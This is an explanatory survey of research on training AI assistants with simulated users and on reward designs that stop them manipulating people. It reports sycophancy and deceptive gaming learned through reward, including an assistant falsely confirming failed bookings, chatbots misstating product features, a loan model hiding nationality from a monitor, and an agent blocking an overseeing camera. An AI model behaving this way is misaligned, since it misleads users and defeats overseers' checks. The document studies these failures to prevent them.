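On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulses. That May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before the release had looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

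The episode suggests that feedback gaming isn't limited to simulated users. Real people also favoured agreement in their ratings, strongly enough to contribute to a visible change in a major product. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings.

The OpenAI case also differs from whole-conversation training. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, and OpenAI didn't describe giving earlier replies credit for later ratings. The model could therefore learn to please users without any reward for first making them easier to please. The training OpenAI described also didn't involve simulated users, so the case can't show whether habits learned in simulation carry over to real people.

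### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains an assistant with a reward for changing simulated users over several turns and then measures how real people change when they talk to it. Suh and colleagues used simulated conversations and real people, but they rewarded the assistant for being helpful. El and Zou rewarded influence, but only in single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of belief over whole conversations, but they trained their reward model on data from people.

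Existing results support different guesses about how such an experiment would turn out. Habits an assistant learned from a plain role-playing simulator had no detectable benefit with real people, and manipulative habits learned the same way might fail too. But in Wen and colleagues' study, students also accepted faulty programs that had passed simple tests, because the tests missed the same errors the students did. Manipulation learned in simulation may therefore transfer best when the simulator accurately reproduces real people's weaknesses.

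## Do more realistic simulators remove the problem?

More realistic simulators can keep an assistant from learning habits that work only on simulated users. Realism alone doesn't stop it from learning to influence people, because a simulator that reproduces people accurately also reproduces what makes them easy to influence. The main ways of building better simulators differ in what they copy from people, and researchers have trained assistants with only some of the resulting simulators.

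### Copying what people write

The simplest way to make a simulator more realistic is to fine-tune a language model on real users' messages, as Suh and colleagues did for the simulator used to train the assistant that people preferred. When they increased this simulator's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of WildBench requirements met by the assistant trained with it rose from 60.7% to 64.8%. Increasing a role-playing simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters made no significant difference, perhaps because a more fluent role-player doesn't behave more like a real user.

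Fine-tuning teaches the simulator to predict the exact message a user wrote, although the same person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead trained a simulator to pass as that person. An LLM judge sees the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply looks more authentic) to 7 (the simulated one does), and the reward is

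$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Scores above 5 earn nothing extra, because early versions learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. In a test, 360 participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time on Reddit. Guessing would give 50%, so the chat simulator may still exaggerate what people expect a human to sound like.

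Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not train an assistant with this simulator, and their test checked only whether a message looks right at one point in a recorded conversation. A simulated customer could sound exactly like a real one and still accept an offer the real one would refuse.

Role-playing models also tend to drift from their assigned persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train simulators to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. An LLM judge rewarded each message for consistency, for example with the persona or with earlier messages. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, but they report no effect on an assistant. A stable persona should make it harder for an assistant to benefit from a simulated user who forgets an objection. But real people change their minds, and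 a judge that treats every changed opinion as a contradiction would produce a simulated user who is too hard to persuade.

### Why small errors matter in long conversations

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much a simulator's errors can distort an assistant's expected return $J$:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

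Here $H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's responses at turn $i$ differ from real users'. An early error counts more because it affects every later turn. If the error is the same at each turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. This is a worst case, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

They then trained a simulator to imitate recorded dialogues, a step they call calibration, and used it to train Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. BLEU, the score for document editing, measures overlap with a target text.

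| Training | Accuracy in maths | BLEU in editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Role-playing simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

The benefit is clearest in editing, where training with the role-playing simulator left the assistant worse than it was without training. The 2.2-point gain in maths is smaller than the variation between runs.

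Wang, Yuan and colleagues used dialogues in which a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, although they present this as calibration to human behaviour. Their results therefore show that a small simulator can benefit from copying a larger one. They also gave the simulator the correct answer so that it could reject wrong ones. Real students don't have the answer, so this makes the simulator less realistic but harder to fool.

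### MIMESIS: learning from what users were thinking

Phan and colleagues built their simulator, MIMESIS, in three steps and then trained an agent with it:

1. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the user's next message in real conversations.
2. They added data from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which users reported why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought of this kind before each message.
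3. They used reinforcement learning on many simulation tasks. One of them covers 13 behaviours found in ThoughtTrace, such as hiding the criteria for a good answer, gradually changing the goal and refusing to clarify. The simulator earns reward for showing the behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment, and loses reward for merely describing it.
4. They froze the simulator and trained an agent against it with GRPO, using task rewards.

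In another version, a coach model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message after each of the agent's replies, then writes a short note on how to improve the reply. The program compares how likely each token of the original reply is with and without the note, and most strongly reinforces the tokens that the note makes more likely. After training, the agent works without notes.

The researchers tested the agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that none of the agents had trained with. The average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.54 with MIMESIS, and 31.09 with MIMESIS and coaching. The ranking was the same with all nine users. This is good evidence that the agents learned more than the quirks of one simulator, but no people took part in these tests.

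MIMESIS and other specially trained simulators also made the difficulty of customer service tasks more realistic. Phan and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading assistant models played the users. With the trained simulators, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. However, Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% for an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If the figure for real users comes from that study, part of the gap is due to a better agent rather than easier users.

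Through coaching, the agent also learns what users think but don't say. Suppose a simulated user privately thinks "I don't follow this, but it sounds authoritative" and writes only "OK, thanks". A coach trying to help the user would recommend a clearer explanation, while one trying to raise approval could recommend sounding more authoritative. A more detailed picture of the user is useful for either purpose, although the task rewards in this experiment gave little reason to pursue the second.

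### A simulator that rates the assistant

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes a simulator whose opinion provides the reward. Its training began with 135,901 WildChat conversations. For each user message after the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote what the user probably thought of the assistant's last reply, including a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user was criticising, praising or doing neither.

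The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to produce this evaluation followed by the user's message. In one example, the simulated user thinks the assistant has misunderstood the setup and rates the reply 2, but writes only "try something different". A judge that reads only the conversation has to guess how dissatisfied this user is.

Finally, the researchers used the 4-billion-parameter simulator to train a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the average rating over the conversation as the reward. They compared this with other simulators and with an outside judge. The last column shows the share of WildBench requirements that the assistant met.

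| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator's rating | 40.5% |
| Trained on users' messages only | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Trained on messages and evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Trained on messages and evaluations | Simulator's rating | 41.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from training with a simulator at all, and making it more realistic added less than two points. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.2 and 1.0, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The practical advantage of using the simulator's rating is that it reduced the computation by more than half. WildBench tests single replies, and a Gemini model scored them, so the results don't show how the assistant would affect people over a conversation.

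In a separate check on 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulator's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing simulator of the same size. Even at 0.38, the assistant still has many ways to get high ratings from the simulator without pleasing people.

The researchers restricted the simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could notice, such as a skipped instruction or the wrong format, and excluded judgements that require knowledge users lack. This is realistic, but it is especially relevant to influence because, as with CollabLLM's simulated user, errors that the user can't recognise don't lower the rating.

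### Accurate users and sceptical users

Realism doesn't remove the influence incentive, because if real people reward a reply that misleads them, an accurate simulator will reward it too. A realistic simulator would share many more of people's blind spots than the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward.

A simulator that reproduces the whole range of users will also include the few who reward harmful advice, along with the real clues that identify them. An assistant that learned to target simulated users by an arbitrary clue, such as a favourite colour, would have little success with people, but it could have much more if it learned to recognise real signs of loneliness or gullibility.

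A developer might therefore prefer simulated users who are more sceptical than people. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a user at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. Before each message, the simulator reasons about what the agent is trying to achieve, plans its response and updates its levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. Training rewards it for recognising a trap and answering with a counterargument.

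The researchers tested it in 220 situations where an agent used one of 11 pressure tactics, such as false urgency or an appeal to money already spent. GPT-4o scored the larger version 74.5 for strategy, compared with 52.9 for its base model, with reasoning switched on. Zhang and colleagues argue that tracking the user's state stops agents from manipulating the simulator through shortcuts.

They also trained sales and hiring agents with this simulator. These agents did better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1 as the user, and the sales agent did particularly well with assertive customers on a tight budget. The researchers didn't measure manipulation, so the sales agent may have learned to find offers that suited these customers or become better at overcoming their objections.

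The earlier example of the wavering user shows why the second outcome is possible. Suppose the assistant can play down the risk crudely, by denying it, or subtly, by mentioning only true facts that favour the investment. With the same ratings as before, raising the chance of buying by $\Delta p$ gains $3\Delta p - 1$ points. Suppose also that, with real people, denial raises the chance by 0.1 and selective facts raise it by 0.5.

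| Simulated user | Effect of denial | Effect of selective facts | What the assistant learns | Gain with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 0.6 | 0.5 | Denial | −0.7 |
| Accurate | 0.1 | 0.5 | Selective facts | +0.5 |
| Sceptical | 0 | 0.4 | Selective facts | +0.5 |
| Very sceptical | 0 | 0.2 | Balanced advice | 0 |

Training with the accurate or sceptical simulated user teaches the assistant a method of influence that works on people. The method it learns from the gullible user fails with them. Only the very sceptical user removes the incentive to influence, but such a user might also ignore good advice, so the assistant would learn less about giving it. The numbers are invented, so this is an argument and not experimental evidence. The results of training depend on which methods the assistant tries and how well each works on people.

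Accuracy does help with safety testing. If the assistant earns more reward by presenting facts selectively to an accurate simulator, the developer can discover this before real users talk to the assistant. A gullible simulator would draw the developer's attention to a method of influence that doesn't work on real users.

### When the assistant moves away from the data

A simulator that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate. WildChat's first release, which several of these simulators learned from, contains conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Reinforcement learning changes the behaviour of the assistant being trained, so the simulator has to predict how people would respond to replies unlike any in its data. Its predictions are likely to be especially poor for manipulation, since few of the recorded users can have talked to an assistant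 whose training had made it good at manipulation.

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) trace one cause of this drift to how developers describe the user. Developers often have a language model read a whole conversation and summarise the user, for example as someone who ends up frustrated. But the frustration may have been caused by bad answers from the assistant in that conversation. A simulator given that description will act frustrated even when a new assistant answers perfectly.

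In their numerical example, customers buy one product 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it and another product 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something. A new assistant always recommends the better product, so it should make a sale 80% of the time. But if the simulator decides in advance whether each customer will buy, using the old rate, the new assistant still makes a sale only 50% of the time.

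A simulator like this could also hide manipulation, because pushing the customer harder wouldn't change the outcome either. And if the old assistant talked somebody into wanting a product, a summary of what the user wanted may wrongly list it as their goal from the beginning.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose describing the user only by traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, or working out the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far. The developer can also tell the simulator what kind of assistant it is talking to. They tested the last two remedies on data from people shopping for shoes with 13 assistants that differed in style, training simulators on nine of the assistants and testing them on the other four. The table shows the variance in the total length of a user's messages in simulation, divided by the variance among people.

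| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed description | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| Fixed description, told about the assistant | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State updated each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| State updated each turn, told about the assistant | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

With the fixed description, the error grew by about 42% per turn. People averaged 11.7 words per message to an extremely terse assistant, while this simulator averaged 25.4 and expressed negative feelings more than twice as often. With both remedies, it averaged 11.8 words, and the mood of its messages nearly matched that of people's.

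The comparison with human data makes this strong evidence about style and mood, but it doesn't cover changes of belief. The new assistants also differed only in their written instructions, which don't describe habits an assistant has picked up through reinforcement learning. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest summarising an assistant's observed behaviour when its instructions are hidden. A developer could do the same here, but would have to keep updating the summary as training continued.

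*ConvApparel* (2026) describes a check for drift called *counterfactual validation*. The developer pairs the simulator with an assistant that behaves differently from those in the simulator's training data, then checks whether the simulator reacts as people do. For example, it should show more frustration when a bad assistant replaces a good one. A similar test for influence would check whether a misleading reply changes the simulator's beliefs as much as it changes people's.

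### Short rollouts and retraining

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and they suggest two further remedies. One is short rollouts. The simulator and the assistant pick up a real conversation partway through and continue it for only a turn or two, so errors have less time to accumulate. In the formula above, the worst case is 3δ for two turns, compared with 15δ for five.

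The disadvantage is that the assistant can't learn plans that take longer than the rollout. The opening also comes from a conversation with an older assistant, so the new one gets less practice recovering from its own mistakes. Short rollouts limit slow strategies such as building up dependence, but they don't remove the incentive to influence the user. With the wavering user, a single later rating is enough to reward playing down the risk.

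The other remedy is to collect new conversations between people and the current assistant, retrain the simulator on them, and then continue training the assistant. This is expensive, and it exposes people to an unfinished assistant, which simulation was supposed to avoid. It does correct false incentives, because if the assistant has learned a trick that works only on the simulator, the new conversations will show people rejecting it. But if the trick also works on people, it will still work on the retrained simulator.

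## Can the reward be designed so that changing the user does not pay?

Training with an accurate simulator rewards any influence that works on people, so some researchers have tried changing the reward instead. For the user who is wavering over the shares, playing down the risk scores 0.8 points more than balanced advice over two ratings. A developer could remove that advantage by giving the first reply no credit for the second rating, or by calculating the second rating as if the user had not been swayed. They could also deduct points for the user's false beliefs, or ask for the rating only after the shares have risen or fallen. Or they could keep the reward and remove bad conversations from the training data.

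### Foresight from an overseer

Turn-by-turn training gives no credit for making a user easier to please later, but it also gives no credit for a clarifying question that pays off two turns later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of that second kind of credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimises each step on its own, but the reward for a step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

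$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule. It has to judge an action by what seems likely to follow, without seeing what actually follows.

In the cover letter example, a generic letter received an immediate reward of 0.6, and asking which job it was for received 0.2. If an overseer adds 0.6 to the question because the answer will improve later drafts, and adds nothing to the letter, the question scores 0.8 and the letter 0.6. The overseer has no such reason to approve of playing down the risk of the shares, so that reply gets only its own rating of 6, which is lower than the 7 for balanced advice.

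Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. It received reward if the tests were correct, however little they covered, and if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

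The second task comes closer to influencing a user, because the first step determines what the next decision-maker knows. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

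With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances as a cause for concern, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality in the application.

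The third task was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. It could get more reward by using another block to obstruct a camera, which would otherwise end the episode after the first success. Agents optimised over many steps learned to do this, while an agent optimised one step at a time did not. Horizons in between sometimes gave the best results. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but could still complete it without obstructing the camera.

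### Why the overseer must not watch the outcome

One way to estimate a reply's later usefulness is to continue the conversation and see how it goes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting it make the decision, and using the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the assistant learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model.

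CollabLLM's reward also depends on simulated continuations, so a reply that sways the simulated user can still earn a higher reward for doing so, even if the algorithm optimises each reply separately. Farquhar and colleagues place rewards based on such simulated outcomes near the unsafe end of their range of approval rewards. With a perfect simulator, the incentives would be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who wants MONA's protection therefore has to give up measuring replies by their simulated outcomes, which made CollabLLM attractive, and rely instead on a prediction by someone who understands why a clarifying question is useful.

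This limits what the assistant can learn, because an excellent strategy earns no approval if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring instead. They developed the method for future systems whose strategies people might be unable to evaluate.

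MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained learned this kind of gaming from single replies in therapy-talk and political-questions. MONA would help in these cases only if the overseer recognised the reply as harmful and the overseer's approval counted for more than the user's pleasure at the reply.

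The overseer can also become a target of influence. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval for its current action. A reply could earn approval by convincing the overseer that it will help. The MONA experiments included no simulated users, so they provide only indirect evidence about influence in conversations.

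### Ignoring reward that comes through the changed user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers a way to keep credit for later turns while removing the part that comes from a change in the user. It calls a part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent then maximises the reward it would get if the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would have after some default action $\bar a$:

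$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. With the path-specific objective, the program calculates the reward as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It therefore has no incentive to move the person or to keep them where they are.

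For the wavering user, the delicate state could be the decision to buy, with balanced advice as the default. The program would then have the user buy with a probability of 0.2, whichever reply the assistant gave. Playing down the risk would earn a reward of 12.6 and balanced advice 13.6, so the assistant would no longer gain reward by influencing the user.

A simulator makes this possible in principle because a developer can run a parallel conversation with the default reply and copy the user's decision from it. With real people, experiments alone can't identify such effects over more than one step.

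Specifying the delicate state is the hard part in practice. A purchase is a single yes-or-no fact, but trust, understanding and mood affect everything a simulated user writes, and no separate variable records them. The developer also has to decide which changes are legitimate. If the delicate state includes the student's understanding in the tutoring example, making the student try the problem first also drops to 12.6, and the assistant learns to write out the solution. So the developer has to protect what a user believes about a company while leaving the assistant free to change what a student believes about algebra. The paper describes this as a complicated ethical decision.

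Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that users stay the same. The paper tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the service as fair to influence. Interests changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But they still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The paper therefore adds a third requirement, *stability*, which means that behaviour not aimed at the delicate state is unlikely to harm it. If users pick up an assistant's opinions simply by talking to it, their own opinions aren't stable, and the method won't protect those opinions.

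### Penalising false beliefs

Another approach lets the assistant change the user's beliefs but reduces its reward if they become less accurate. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss of accuracy as *belief misalignment*.

Their main example is a house sale. A seller wants a buyer to come to a showing, and the house has five features, such as its size and whether it has a garage. The truth about them is a list $\phi$ of zeros and ones. The buyer's belief $b$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, which a language model estimates from the conversation. Over $n$ messages from the seller, the measure is

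$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^{\,n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{\,0} \rVert_1\right)$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the differences over all features. The score is the buyer's final distance from the truth minus their initial distance, divided by the number of messages. Suppose the house is small and the buyer initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it is large. The distance for that feature grows by 0.4 if the seller calls the house spacious and the buyer's estimate rises to 0.9, and shrinks by 0.4 if the seller admits that it is small and the estimate falls to 0.1.

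Unlike a general penalty on influence, this measure distinguishes the tutor, who brings the student closer to the truth, from the assistant that leads the user away from the truth by playing down a risk. It can also detect when someone misleads with true statements, provided the false conclusion concerns one of the listed features.

Abdulhai and colleagues used four tasks, in which the model acted as a house seller, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and one of two parties dividing a set of items. They asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788. The next best measure, how far beliefs move in any direction, correlated at 0.738, and the number of false statements at 0.609.

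They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task alone. The table shows some of the results, with task reward for the seller's success and belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version of the same model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Larger Llama (70B), instructed to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
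| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for task reward and less misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO for less misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The main result is a 77.6% reduction, from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 with PPO. Abdulhai and colleagues say this involved no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Supervised training on filtered conversations achieved a smaller reduction without harming task performance. The percentage is hard to interpret because the unscaled measure can be negative, so the percentage reduction depends on which value is rescaled to zero.

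The PPO result also does not show whether such a penalty can overcome an incentive to mislead. Belief misalignment was the training reward for that model, so no other reward favoured misleading the user. KTO with both goals is a more relevant test, but KTO for task reward alone made the seller less successful than before training. The optimisation was apparently too weak to show how much deception a stronger seller would learn, or how large a penalty would prevent it. For the wavering user, the penalty for playing down the risk would need to be at least 0.8 points larger than the penalty for balanced advice.

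The formula also has loopholes. If a seller misleads the buyer about two features and informs them equally well about two others, the changes cancel out and the score is the same as for saying nothing. A seller can also halve the score by adding as many irrelevant messages as there are relevant ones, because the score is an average over messages. Penalising each feature separately, without averaging, would close both loopholes.

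Two other limits are harder to remove. The listener is simulated and trusting, so the penalty depends on whether a language model correctly estimates what a person would come to believe. If a misleading hint would fool people but doesn't fool the simulated listener, the assistant is not penalized. The developer also has to know the truth, which is easy for an invented house but much harder when a user asks whether to leave a job. The measure does not obviously apply to opinions that are neither true nor false, or to a user's growing dependence on the assistant.

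### Asking for the rating later

A false belief often causes harm after the conversation, when the user acts on it. In ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF), people rate a reply before they see the consequences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulate the consequences and ask for the rating afterwards.

In the main setting, a shopping chatbot knows the features of three products and a simulated customer doesn't. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and asks the chatbot questions before deciding whether to buy. With immediate feedback, the customer judges the service right after deciding, while with hindsight, they first learn whether the product meets their need. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes, and its preferences between pairs of conversations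 became the training data.

Liang and colleagues argue that rating the chatbot in hindsight, after a simulated outcome, removes the reward for raising false hopes. The chatbot can affect what the customer expects from a television but not the television's resolution, and the outcome can be simulated without using the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues also prove that, in general, hindsight reduces the misalignment caused by ratings based on expectations.

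The researchers scored each customer's outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. During training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim 8K resolution for two televisions that didn't have it. During training on hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the score rose. The researchers found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

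They also tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person had a requirement to meet, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Training | First rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Customer's score | Regret |
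|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study provides strong evidence that the timing of a simulated rating can affect whether real people are later misled. It also comes close to the experiment missing from the research on transfer, because deceptive habits rewarded by simulated customers led real customers to make bad purchases. But the study didn't include the chatbot as it was before training, so it can't show how much of the harm came from training on immediate feedback. The participants also chose from fixed questions, received prepared answers and couldn't check the products in other ways, such as by reading reviews, as real shoppers can.

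The method depends on simulating the right consequences. In the action-advice environment of Williams and colleagues, the risky act always turned out well, so the later rating rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. Waiting helps the wavering user only if the simulation continues until the shares fall, and they should rise in some simulated futures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events may need a more adaptive simulation.

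Hindsight ratings also correct mistaken expectations better than they protect a user's values. The mathematical argument treats preferences as fixed, but the recommendations can change them. Once converted to conspiracy theories, Bob would be satisfied with the recommendations that changed him, so a rating given at the end would reward them.

Hindsight feedback directly conflicts with MONA, which requires that the reward not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues say that such feedback can bring back multi-step strategies, as happened in the loan experiment when they based approval on outcomes. They consider it safer for future, more capable systems to rely on foresight and use other methods against gaming within a single reply. But an overseer who relies on foresight can be misled by a false promise, the problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve.

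The better choice depends on what happens after the conversation. The assistant can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so a rating given in hindsight is much harder to game. But if the only consequence is that a simulated user later feels good about having left their partner, the assistant may have already changed the user who gives the rating. In that case, an overseer's judgement of the advice itself is probably safer, though less informed.

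### Adding safety data and removing bad conversations

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that change the training data but leave the user's rating in place. They first mixed in examples from two public datasets of human preferences about safe and helpful replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, treating preferred replies as good examples and rejected ones as bad. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

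The safety examples did improve the assistant's scores on the tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer could therefore conclude that they had worked, even though the assistant was still giving harmful advice to the simulated users. Those users still rewarded the advice, and the assistant could learn from both the rewards and the safety examples because the examples mostly concerned other situations.

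The second remedy was a veto. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation, and the program removed those it judged harmful before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a longer set of principles, like a constitution
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations kept as bad examples instead of removed.

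The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best, and the benefits of the finer scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined. In the booking task, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about a trip. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect, since users usually discover a false claim when they have no ticket, but may never learn that the booking failed if they have decided to stay at home.

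Suppose users give an average rating of 9 to a false confirmation, 7 to a reply that talks them out of the trip, and 3 to an honest report of the error. If the judge vetoes every false confirmation but misses the replies that talk users out of the trip, those replies become the best-rated behaviour in the remaining data. Users still give honest reports of errors low ratings, so training reinforces the highest-rated reply that the judge accepts.

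The judge's mistakes were only part of the problem. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised and removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the assistant kept producing it. The assistant had trained only on borderline conversations that the judge considered harmless, yet it learned from them to behave in ways the judge would have vetoed. Filtering the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished assistant will behave only in ways the filter would allow. Applying the same judge to replies before users see them would catch some of these cases, but not the subtler ones that the judge misses.

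### Penalties that change during training

Since an assistant may find a new way to game the reward once an old one is closed, a fixed list of penalties can become outdated. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the list while training continues. Their method, Dynalize, starts from a reward model trained on human preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the assistant's replies with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list:

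$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to input $x$. A penalty is removed from the list when no reply triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, tested the method on counselling and on writing short stories. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and measured quality with benchmarks that were not used in the reward.

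| Task and benchmark | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training with the reward model alone kept raising its score, but the benchmark scores eventually fell. About 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties greatly reduced these habits, but the most common ones never disappeared completely.

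Training on whole conversations did not solve the problem by itself. It might have helped, because a reward model that sees the earlier replies could give a lower score to an assistant that begins every message in the same way. In the researchers' test, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient, and the assistant wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average became the reward for all of them. Benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the assistant developed some of the same habits as before. With the penalties, the benchmark scores stayed high.

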